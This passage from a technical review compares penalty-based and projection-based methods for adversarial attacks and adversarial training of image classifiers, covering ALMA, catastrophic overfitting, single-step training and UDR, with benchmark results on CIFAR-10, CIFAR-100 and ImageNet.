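Carlini and Wagner choose the weight by binary search. Matyasko and Chau (2021) explain in *PDPGD* that each value requires a full optimisation from the start. A common setting is 9 values with up to 10,000 steps each. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports that the best weight can vary by orders of magnitude between images and between models, so the attacker has to repeat the search for every image.

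### Updating the multiplier at every step

The augmented Lagrangian attack, called ALMA, avoids the restarts by changing μ after every step. Let y measure how far the model is from making a mistake, so that y is positive while the answer is still correct and negative once it is wrong. ALMA adds a penalty P(y) to the distance, and the slope of P at y = 0 is the current μ. The next multiplier comes from the slope at the y that the search has just reached:

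- If y is positive, the slope is μ + 2μρy + ρ²y²/2, which is larger than μ.
- If y is negative, the slope is μ/(1 − ρy)², which is smaller than μ.

ρ sets how sharply the penalty curves. With μ = 1 and ρ = 1, the penalty's slope is about 2.13 at y = 0.5 and about 0.44 at y = −0.5. The penalty therefore pushes the perturbation harder towards causing a mistake until the model makes one, then pushes less, which lets the distance shrink again.

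Using these slopes directly made μ jump, so ALMA averages each new slope with the old μ. In a run of 1,000 steps, the new μ is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the new slope. In the example above, μ would move from 1 to about 1.11 or 0.94. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the L2 length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. Every 10 steps, the attack multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no mistake and y has fallen by less than 5%.

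With L2 distance on CIFAR-10, ALMA reached a typical perturbation length of 0.40 in 100 steps, while the Carlini–Wagner attack reached the same length after about 8,000 pairs of passes. For LPIPS, "Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks" compares ALMA with a Carlini–Wagner-style search and with the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack needs a radius as input, so the paper used a binary search to find the smallest radius at which it succeeded on each image. The distances are medians over images, combined across three networks per dataset.

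| Attack | CIFAR-10 distance | Forward passes | ImageNet distance | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner-style search | 0.0047 | 6,658 | 0.0207 | 4,950 |
| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack | 0.0539 | 1,118 | 0.0579 | 1,211 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.0247 | 100 | 0.0159 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.0060 | 1,000 | 0.0113 | 1,000 |

Every attack in the table uses nearly as many backward passes as forward passes. For about the same computation, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack needed distances nine times as large as ALMA's on CIFAR-10 and five times as large on ImageNet. It was the strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, but evidently far from the best possible search under LPIPS. How an attack adjusts its multiplier can therefore matter a great deal. The comparison includes no projected LPIPS attack, so we can't tell from it how well a similarly refined projection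 would do.

### Primal–dual updates and proximal steps

Matyasko and Chau also update the perturbation and the multiplier together. They describe the attack as a two-player game. The first player changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted sum of its length and a smooth loss. The second raises the weight on the loss while the model's answer is correct and lowers it once the answer is wrong. The second player uses the actual label instead of the smooth loss because the label decides whether the attack has worked.

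On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with L2 distance, averaged over three networks, this attack took 1,157 seconds with 10 random starts, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took 15,230 seconds. This attack also reduced accuracy slightly more, to 36.1% compared with 37.5%, averaged over five radii. Ordinary projected ascent with 100 starts took 12,267 seconds and reduced accuracy to 36.9%.

The time for projected ascent covers separate searches at five radii, whereas a minimum-distance attack gives results for every radius at once. Matyasko and Chau count this as an advantage of their method. Having results for every radius helps when testing a model at many radii, but adversarial training with a fixed radius needs only one search per image.

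Their main version replaces the gradient of the distance with a proximal step, which suits norms that are not smooth. After an ordinary step on the loss has led to a perturbation v, the proximal step moves to the u that minimises

λ‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂²

For the L2 norm, this shortens v by λ. If v = (0.3, 0.4) and λ = 0.1, the length falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and u = (0.24, 0.32).

The proximal step is fast only when its small minimisation problem has a closed-form solution, and for norms such solutions are closely related to projection. The L∞ version, for example, uses a projection onto an L1 ball, the set of perturbations whose entries have absolute values that add up to at most a given amount. LPIPS has no closed form for either the projection or the proximal step, so proximal steps don't solve the difficulty with it. The plain gradient version would work with any differentiable distance, but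 Matyasko and Chau tested only norms.

### Rules that connect features

Some inputs must satisfy rules as well as a distance limit. In a loan application, the debt-to-income ratio must match the debt and income, and an altered application that breaks this rule is easy to detect. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) expresses each rule as g(x + δ) ≤ b, where g can be any differentiable function.

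Their attack gives every rule its own multiplier. After each step on the perturbation, it updates the multiplier of each rule by

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ · (g(x + δ) − b))

where ρ is the penalty weight for that rule. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, a violation of 0.2 raises the multiplier to 0.7, and a margin of 0.2 lowers it to 0.3. If the margin is 0.5 or more, the multiplier drops to zero and the rule no longer affects the search. At regular intervals, the attack also increases ρ for the rules that the input still breaks, up to a fixed maximum.

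In the experiments, an attack succeeded only if the model's prediction was wrong and the altered input satisfied all the constraints. The perturbation's L2 norm could be at most 0.4. The main competing attack, MoEvA2, is an evolutionary algorithm that searches for inputs without using gradients. The larger budget allowed 625 steps instead of 300 and gave MoEvA2 ten times as many candidates.

| Data | Lagrangian attack, smaller budget | MoEvA2, smaller budget | PGD, smaller budget | Lagrangian attack, larger budget | MoEvA2, larger budget |
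|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | 45.2% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 56.6% | 69.4% |
| Network traffic | 83.8% | 63.4% | 2.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Medical devices | 97.8% | 95.2% | 12.6% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Water treatment | 91.2% | 89.0% | 32.8% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Water distribution | 25.6% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

With the larger budget, MoEvA2 caught up on most of the data and did clearly better on loans, but each of its steps took from 6 to more than 100 times as long. PGD did badly because it ignored the rules. This shows that the rules matter, but it isn't evidence against projecting onto them, since this version of PGD never did so.

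Nishad and colleagues come closer to testing projection in a separate experiment, where they look for a single perturbation that works on many inputs. One competing method, ConAML, enforces linear rules by projection. On unseen medical-device data, the Lagrangian method succeeded on 75.4% of inputs and ConAML on 35.1%. On network traffic, the figures were 58.3% and 10.3%. However, ConAML also processes the training inputs one at a time, while the Lagrangian method uses all of them in each update, so the projection may explain little of the gap.

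Projection would have been easy for the two water systems, where the rule was a linear inequality, c · (x + δ) ≤ b, that Nishad and colleagues learned from normal sensor readings. Subtracting the right multiple of c gives the nearest point that satisfies one such inequality. The Lagrangian approach is more useful for nonlinear rules, or for many interacting rules, where satisfying one can break another.

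### Limits on moving brightness

A limit on the Wasserstein distance also takes a lot of computation to project onto. WRM uses this distance to compare data distributions, but it can also compare two images with the same total brightness, with brightness in place of probability. If a row of three pixels has values (1, 0, 0), changing it to (0, 1, 0) moves one unit of brightness by one pixel, which is a Wasserstein distance of 1. Changing it to (0, 0, 1) moves the unit by two pixels, which is a distance of 2. The two changes have the same L2 norm and the same L∞ norm.

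To project onto a Wasserstein ball, the attacker has to find the image nearest to the current one that is within the allowed Wasserstein distance of the original. This means choosing a transport plan, a table with one entry for each pair of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its plan has 614,656 entries. The problem is convex, unlike projection with LPIPS, so a solver can find the true nearest image. But it has no closed-form solution, and the attacker has to solve it again whenever a step leaves the ball.

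In 2019, Eric Wong, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter built an attack for this limit using a method they call projected Sinkhorn iterations. Standard Sinkhorn iterations solve a slightly smoothed transport problem by rescaling the rows and columns of the table in turn until their totals match the two images. The projected version must also keep the transport cost within the limit and find the nearest image.

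Relaxation helps less with the Wasserstein distance than with LPIPS. A forward pass through a network gives the LPIPS distance, but the Wasserstein distance is the optimal value of a transport problem, so an attacker who penalises it must still solve one at each step. The attacker could instead search over the transport plan directly, because the transport cost is a weighted sum of the plan's entries and is easy to penalise. This would avoid projecting onto the ball, but the attacker would have to adjust 614,656 numbers instead of 784.

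## How many steps are needed and what they cost

For L∞ and L2 limits, the number of gradient steps determines nearly all the computation in both methods. With K search steps, projected gradient ascent and a fixed penalty each take K + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes per weight update. Clipping δ or subtracting 2λδ from the gradient adds almost no computation to a step. Consistent with this, Sinha and colleagues reported that WRM took about as long to run as other adversarial methods. A penalty reduces computation only if its search converges in fewer steps or it replaces a slow projection, such as the one for LPIPS.

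### How quickly the penalised search converges

The smoothness constant β gives a limit on the number of steps. With the cost ‖δ‖² and a step size of 1/(2λ), each step of gradient ascent replaces δ by

∇L(θ, x + δ, y) / (2λ)

The gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, so after each step the distance to the maximum is at most β/(2λ) times its previous value. The table shows how many steps are enough to reduce the initial distance by 99%.

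| 2λ divided by β | Largest fraction left after each step | Steps | Pairs of passes, with the weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 21 | 22 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 49 | 50 |

Fast convergence therefore comes with short perturbations. In the first row, the adversary moves a quarter of G/β, the limit on distance under WRM's guarantee. In the last row, it moves about 91% of that limit but may need twelve times as many steps. These are worst-case figures, so a particular image may need fewer steps. The bound does not apply below the threshold.

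A trainer who wants a particular radius must also find the λ that produces it. If this takes seven training runs, as in the example from Ramirez and colleagues, training with 7 inner steps takes 56 pairs of passes per batch across all runs, instead of 8. Projected training doesn't need these extra runs because the radius is an input.

### Reusing gradients and shortening the search

Most work on reducing the cost of adversarial training has started from the projected method. One backward pass can compute the gradients for the weights and the image together, but the standard loop uses only one of them each time. Free adversarial training, a method from 2019, uses both:

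1. Take a batch of images and start from the perturbations left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass at x + δ, and compute both gradients.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient. Move δ by a sign step with the image gradient, then clip it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch m times before taking the next one.

The trainer also makes m times fewer passes through the dataset, so the total compute stays close to that of ordinary training. However, the network trains on the same images several times in a row, and each step on δ uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update.

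Fast adversarial training, from 2020, returns to FGSM's single sign step but starts from a random point in the allowed set. After the step, it clips the perturbation and updates the weights. Each update takes two forward and two backward passes, regardless of the radius.

YOPO, short for "you only propagate once", saves computation by running most of the repeated passes through the first layer alone. By the chain rule, the image gradient is

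J₁ᵀp

where J₁ is the table of derivatives of the first layer's output with respect to the image, and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. YOPO runs a full pass to find p, holds it fixed, and takes n steps on δ that recompute only the first layer. It then runs another full pass to update p. Five full passes with three steps each give 15 updates to δ. The approximation works best if the layers above the first respond almost linearly, because p then hardly changes as the image moves.

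| Method | Full pairs of passes per weight update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| Projected ascent or fixed penalty, K steps | K + 1 |
| Free | 1 |
| Fast | 2 |
| YOPO, m full passes | m, plus mn passes through the first layer |

None of these shortcuts depends on clipping, so a trainer could also use them with a fixed penalty by subtracting 2λδ from the image gradient. But the convergence theorem for WRM requires an accurate inner search, so shortening the search weakens the guarantee.

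*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reran 21 training methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 network and training schedule. The methods included Free and Fast but not YOPO. Free training took 1,979 seconds and reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Fast training took 1,902 seconds and averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. Multi-step projected training took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.5%.

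That last figure comes from testing a running average of the weights from training. Without this weight averaging, projected training reached only 44.3%. Pan and Yao also apply weight averaging to the fast methods, so the higher figure is the fair comparison. Measured against it, Free and Fast lost 6 or 7 points of robust accuracy while cutting the training time by more than two thirds.

### Catastrophic overfitting

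Networks trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose almost all robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one pass through the data, while their accuracy under the single-step training attack stays high or rises. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, explains why the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM resisted FGSM but not multi-step attacks.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between the last checkpoint before catastrophic overfitting and the next one, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's perturbation and a multi-step attack's perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The single step had stopped finding harmful perturbations,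 and the network was in effect training on clean images.

The training loss changes little when robustness collapses. Pan moved in a straight line from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Weak tests can also hide the failure. Under a 3-step attack with steps of 2/255, measured accuracy rose to 86%, while the 10-step attack broke the same model.

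### The link to non-linearity

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point to describe the loss along the whole step. Training can make this approximation fail, because the network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust throughout the allowed set or by bending the loss surface so that the loss is low at the point where the single step lands.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found the second pattern, which they call epsilon overfitting. They took a collapsed model trained with single steps of 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of other lengths. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so a smaller change in the same direction did more damage.

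In extreme cases, a step that should raise the loss lowers it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse.

Comparing the image gradient g at the random start with the gradient g′ at the end of the step measures the bending. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and their cosine is 1. Single-step training already computes g for the attack, and the backward pass for the weight update can compute g′ with almost no extra work. In one FGSM run, this cosine started to fall at about batch 3,775, and the single-step and multi-step accuracies visibly diverged about 50 batches later. Pan measured a related cosine, between the training attack and a multi-step attack, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches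 before the collapse.

Other accounts concern what the network learns. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the collapsed network loses almost all the features it had shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, where a model learns to respond to a particular trigger pattern. Both accounts are compatible with a bent loss surface, since a network that recognises the training perturbation does not need features that resist other perturbations.

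A fixed penalty would not automatically prevent this. If the search starts at δ = 0 and takes one step of size 1/(2λ), it ends at g/(2λ), which points in the same direction as a single L2 step. This point is close to the maximum only if β is much smaller than 2λ. Training can increase β, so a multiplier that was large enough at first may later be too small.

### Remedies

The random start in Fast training makes it harder for the network to fit one exact perturbation, but Pan and Yao's results varied between runs, so the random start is not fully reliable. A later method, N-FGSM, uses larger random noise and omits the clipping step.

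Regularisers penalise the bending more directly. GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at neighbouring points differ. This requires differentiating through a gradient, and in Pan and Yao's tests training with it took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, more than half the time that multi-step training needs. NuAT and related methods penalise the difference between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images, which requires less computation.

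SORA adjusts the length of the step. Let p be the sign of g, and suppose the loss is quadratic along this direction. After a trial step of size α, the slope along p has changed from ‖g‖₁ to p · g′. The slope changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − p · g′/‖g‖₁)

If the slope halves over the trial step α, the best step α* is twice as long as α. Teymourian and colleagues replace α in the numerator with a constant 0.02 and limit α* to twice the radius. They average the slope ratio over earlier batches, so choosing the step length takes no extra passes. At a radius of 8/255, α* reaches its limit when the average ratio is above about 0.68. At a ratio of zero, α* is about 5/255. SORA then draws a random step length between zero and α* for each colour value.

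On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the maximum step length almost throughout training. Adapting the step length mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images. Without it, SORA's accuracy there under a 10-step attack fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Under AutoAttack, the full method reached 35.5% accuracy, while N-FGSM and a regulariser against abnormal adversarial examples each reached 1.9%. A method that works on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on other datasets, and tuning it for each one can use up the computation it was supposed to save.

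N-FGSM and SORA also lose an advantage of the projected method, which keeps every training perturbation within the threat model. SORA's published procedure clips only to the valid pixel range. Its random start can move a colour value by ε and its step can add another 2ε, so a training perturbation can reach three times the radius used in testing.

### Recent single-step results

Several single-step methods now match multi-step training on standard datasets. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack from Pan and Yao's benchmark. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. LIET removes label information during training to prevent the collapse.

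| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step projected ascent, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 s |
| Fast | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 5,612 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 s |

LIET comes within half a point of multi-step training on all three datasets in much less time. NuAT does as well on CIFAR-10 but falls far behind on the others. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the version of the model with the best validation accuracy under a 10-step attack. That version can come from before the collapse, which is probably why plain FGSM still scored 37.3% on CIFAR-10.

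Pan later proposed resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness drops by more than a set amount. The average changes slowly, so it can stay robust while the current weights collapse. Resetting didn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifted too, so the method also penalises the difference between clean and perturbed outputs with two added terms. The reset reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to zero.

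With the reset, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50.49% and 26.90% for multi-step training in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, the method took about half as long as multi-step training.

These results show that a good training method can need only one search step, but not that one step searches as well as ten. The multi-step method in the comparison has no penalty on output differences, and adding the same penalty might improve it too.

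### How exact the search must be

Wang and colleagues' measure c = ε‖g‖₁ − δ · g, the further rise in loss that the current gradient still predicts, helps separate the quality of the search from the rest of the training method. It also describes the failure of a single step. Suppose FGSM starts at the original image and moves to δ = εp, where the gradient is g′. Then

c = ε(‖g′‖₁ − p · g′)

If every entry of the gradient keeps its sign, c is zero and the search has finished. If g′ is unrelated to p, c is about ε‖g′‖₁, the same value as at an unperturbed image with gradient g′. The bending that precedes catastrophic overfitting therefore also makes a single step a poor solution to the inner problem.

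Wang and colleagues found that low values of c matter mainly late in training. Projected ascent easily found perturbations with low c at epoch 10 of 120, but had more difficulty at epochs 60 and 100. Starting training with FGSM made their model more robust and raised the final share of perturbations with c below 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%. They suggest that very hard examples early in training may interfere with learning useful features.

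They then based a training schedule on this. The search for an adversarial example of each image stops once c drops below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at epoch 100. The table compares this schedule with standard adversarial training using projected gradient ascent on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step attack | 30-step attack with a margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
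| Small | Standard | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Small | Declining threshold | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide | Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide | Declining threshold | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The gains shrink to a point or less under the margin-loss attack, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. The schedule should save some passes early in training, but the published loop runs until every image in the batch has met the threshold or it reaches the step limit. One difficult image can therefore cancel much of the saving.

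Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence bound like the one for WRM. The error from an inexact search is at most 2M²c/μ, where M limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the image and μ is the minimum downward curvature. Their bound requires the loss itself to be strongly concave throughout the allowed set, whereas WRM gets its curvature from the penalty. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips between separate peaks, which is impossible for a strongly concave function, so the theorem does not explain why projected training works on networks like Mądry's.

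The search seems to need only moderate accuracy. Extra steps added little robustness in Wang and colleagues' tests, and single-step methods do well if something else keeps the loss surface close to linear. But a search that fails completely, as in catastrophic overfitting, destroys the robustness gained earlier in training.

### Ties between worst perturbations

Even an exact maximiser can give a bad weight update if several perturbations tie for the maximum. Latorre and colleagues showed that a smaller learning rate does not help.

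Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations of the same image give equal loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (3, 1) for the first perturbation and (−1, 1) for the second. A trainer who finds only the first perturbation moves the weights by a small amount t in the direction −(3, 1). To first order, the loss on the first perturbation falls by 10t, but the loss on the second rises by 2t, so the second is now the worst case and the worst-case loss has increased.

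A quarter of the first gradient plus three quarters of the second gives (0, 1). Moving against this combination lowers both losses at the same rate. Latorre and colleagues call their version of this idea Danskin's Descent Direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method starts from a finite set of adversarial examples for the same input and finds the best weighted combination of their gradients. If each example needs its own K-step search and its own weight gradient, M examples take M(K + 1) pairs of passes instead of K + 1.

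On CIFAR-10, this method improved robustness faster early in training than ordinary projected training did, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales activations using averages over the batch). Ordinary projected training did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

It is also unclear how often exact ties occur. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* plots perturbations from different starting points that stay well apart but reach similar losses. If those losses differ even slightly, a short enough weight update can still lower the worst-case loss, but a longer one could make the second-worst perturbation the worst, as in the example.

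A strongly concave penalised objective has only one maximiser, so ties cannot occur. Below WRM's threshold for λ, the penalised problem can have ties too. The search can also stop slightly before reaching the maximum. If the resulting error in the weight gradient is smaller in norm than the true gradient, a step against the approximate gradient still lowers the worst-case loss for a small enough learning rate.

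An inaccurate search can also stop training. Liang and colleagues point out that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights can be zero at a perturbation mistaken for the maximiser, and then the weights do not move even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

### Which loss the adversary should maximise

The search can also maximise the wrong loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the trainer and the adversary should use different losses. Cross-entropy suits the trainer because it gives an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so lowering it limits the error. But the adversary can raise this bound without raising the error, as in Cevher's example with four classes.

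They replace cross-entropy in the search with the margin of each wrong class:

Mⱼ = the score of class j − the score of the correct class

If any margin is positive, the model is wrong. The adversary maximises each margin separately and keeps the perturbation that gives the largest one. If the searches are exact, this finds a perturbation that causes an error whenever the allowed set contains one.

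Cross-entropy equals log(1 + the sum of exp(Mⱼ) over the wrong classes), so with C classes, the perturbation that maximises it has a largest margin within log(C − 1) of the best possible one. This bound is about 2.2 for CIFAR-10 and 4.6 for CIFAR-100. An exact cross-entropy search can therefore miss errors only on images where the best possible margin is no larger than the bound. With two classes the bound is zero, so both losses have the same maximisers.

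On CIFAR-10, a separate 10-step search for each of the nine wrong classes takes 91 pairs of passes, including one for the weight update, while a single 10-step search takes 11. Robey and colleagues report that their method gives about the same robustness as standard adversarial training but avoids robust overfitting. Robust overfitting is a gradual loss of robust accuracy late in training, unlike the sudden collapse of single-step methods.

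A combination of losses can get much of the benefit without these extra searches. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity changed the loss in AutoAttack's self-adjusting search. Their hybrid attack starts the search with cross-entropy, takes a few steps away from the class ranked tenth, and then maximises a margin rescaled by the gaps between the model's scores. The table shows robust accuracy (lower means a stronger attack) for networks of the same architecture at an L∞ radius of 8/255, with the attack time in brackets.

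| Test set | Cross-entropy | Rescaled margin | Hybrid | Separate search for each target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3% (272 s) | 68.2% (276 s) | 67.4% (275 s) | 67.3% (1,938 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.1% (213 s) | 39.6% (216 s) | 38.9% (215 s) | 38.8% (1,241 s) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.4% (648 s) | 32.5% (647 s) | 31.4% (648 s) | 31.3% (3,294 s) |

The hybrid nearly matches the separate searches in a fifth of the time or less. Reversing the order of the losses weakened the attack. Cross-entropy misses more errors on the datasets with more classes, as the log(C − 1) limit suggests, although vanishing gradients may also contribute. All these attacks targeted models that were already trained, so the results don't show whether a hybrid loss would improve training.

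In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora have the adversary maximise a lower bound on the error, which they get by reflecting the usual loss about the origin. For two classes, let z be the correct class's score minus the other's. The usual loss is then log(1 + exp(−z)) and the reflected loss is −log(1 + exp(z)). Both rise as z falls, so they have the same maximisers. But when the model is confidently right, the slope of the usual loss approaches zero and that of the reflected loss approaches −1, which keeps the search moving. They prove that the inner search converges with the reflected loss, but only for two-layer networks.

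A penalised search can use any of these losses. A radius means the same thing under any loss, but the multiplier λ that matches it changes with the loss, because λ converts perturbation size into units of loss.

### Comparing the two methods at equal cost

In Sinha and colleagues' MNIST experiment, WRM made the fewest errors. The experiment was a controlled comparison with equal computation, since WRM and projected training took the same number of inner steps. But Sinha and colleagues matched the radius to WRM's perturbations, so neither method required a search for its setting. If they had fixed the radius first, WRM would have needed extra runs to find the matching λ.

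Pan and Yao's benchmark covers harder datasets and uses AutoAttack, but none of its 21 methods penalises distance from the original image, so it can't show whether a fixed multiplier would give more or less robustness for the same computation. A fair test would fix the radius in advance and give both methods the same total number of passes, including those used to search for λ.

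## Robustness to the perturbations used in training

When the test attack has the same norm and radius as the training attack, the evidence from CIFAR-10 slightly favours a fixed radius over a plain fixed multiplier. Methods that learn the multiplier, or extend the penalty in other ways, have scored higher than projected training in papers that compare them. But most of those gains are small, and the largest was over a weak baseline.

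### What separates the leaderboard scores

RobustBench lists each model's architecture and extra training data but not its inner solver, so a high rank is no evidence for either method. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the April 2026 table, with 73.71% robust accuracy, used 300 million synthetic training images and a very large network, WideResNet-94-16. (The first number gives the depth in layers, and the second the width relative to a standard network.)

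Some papers have several entries in the table, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how much data and size contribute. Each row below compares two entries from the same paper.

| Change | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra real images, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| 20 million synthetic images, WideResNets of similar size | 57.09% | 67.73% |
| From ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10, 100 million synthetic images | 58.50% | 63.38% |
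| From WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, 100 million synthetic images | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| From WideResNet-82-8 to WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 71.59% | 73.71% |

The effect of training length is harder to isolate. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, list the number of epochs, or passes through the data, for five RobustBench models. Of the two WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with 20 million synthetic images, one reaches 67.73% after 200 epochs and the other 67.31% after 2,400. The two networks used different training losses, so a better loss may have made up for the shorter training.

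Other parts of the training method matter too. Among WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra data, the one from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, TRADES scores 53.08%, and the best scores 58.04%. The first two both search within a fixed radius, so the choice between a radius and a penalty can't explain the nine-point gap between them. If a network trained with a penalty scored two or three points higher, the gain would be about as large as the gain from a bigger network in the last two rows of the table, so only a closely matched comparison could show whether the penalty caused it.

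### A learned multiplier and a soft edge

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) made the first of these comparisons in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*. They knew of no practical method based on distributional robustness that matched the best projected training. They also tried WRM but could not get reasonable performance from it.

Their own method, UDR, keeps the duality formula that WRM starts from but learns λ during training. It also changes the cost. If d is the distance from the original image, the cost is

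d, if d is less than ε

ε + (d − ε)/τ, if d is at least ε

A small τ makes the penalty rise steeply outside the radius. As τ approaches zero, this penalty becomes infinite, and Bui and colleagues prove that the problem then becomes ordinary fixed-radius training. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) likewise describes UDR as relaxing the hard ball to a soft penalty.

With α as the step size, each training step runs as follows:

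1. Start at a random point within the radius.
2. Add α times the sign of the loss gradient to δ, then subtract αλ times the gradient of the cost. Repeat, usually 10 times on CIFAR-10.
3. Clip the image to the valid pixel range, without projecting it onto the ball.
4. Raise λ if the average cost over the batch is above ε, and lower it if the average is below ε.
5. Update the weights on the perturbed images.

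They found that τ = 2α works well. On CIFAR-10, where α is 2/255, this makes the cost rise about 64 times as fast outside the radius as inside. (The text of the paper applies the sign to the cost gradient too, while the pseudocode does not. The difference matters, because taking the sign would discard this steepness in step 2.)

Bui and colleagues compared UDR with projected training under three standard losses. PGD-AT uses cross-entropy, TRADES penalises changes in the model's output, and MART also takes the model's confidence into account. In the last three rows of the table, MART is replaced by AWP, which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. They attacked the trained models with AutoAttack at the training radius, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

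| Data and network | Training loss | Clean, projected | Clean, UDR | Robust, projected | Robust, UDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 86.4% | 86.4% | 42.5% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 80.8% | 84.4% | 49.1% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 81.9% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 72.4% | 73.5% | 39.3% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 68.1% | 69.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 68.1% | 67.5% | 44.8% | 48.5% |
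| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT | 84.9% | 84.6% | 52.1% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 85.7% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.6% | 85.5% | 53.9% | 54.4% |

UDR does better in every row, which would be unlikely if it made no difference. But the first six rows use only 1,000 test images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The last three rows use all 10,000 and show gains of between 0.5 and 0.9 points.

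UDR also trained on larger perturbations. By the end of training, their average L∞ size was 0.034, compared with 0.031 for projected training, and 77.9% of the pixels had moved slightly beyond the radius. To test whether this explained UDR's gain, Bui and colleagues ran projected training with a radius of 0.034. Under a 200-step attack at 8/255, this raised accuracy from 46.0% to 46.7%, while UDR reached 48.9%. A radius of 0.037 gave 44.9%. So the larger perturbations account for about a quarter of the gain, at least under this attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

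The rest is harder to attribute. Bui and colleagues credit the learned λ with letting the adversary use information from many images at once. However, no pixel moved by more than 1.1ε, so UDR could not give any image a perturbation several times larger than projected training allows. Their tests of τ also suggest that UDR works as a soft version of the fixed radius. The gain nearly disappeared at very small values of τ, where the constraint approaches the hard ball. At τ = 1, where the cost function is the distance itself, clean accuracy fell to 68.7%.

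### Sharing the budget without a multiplier

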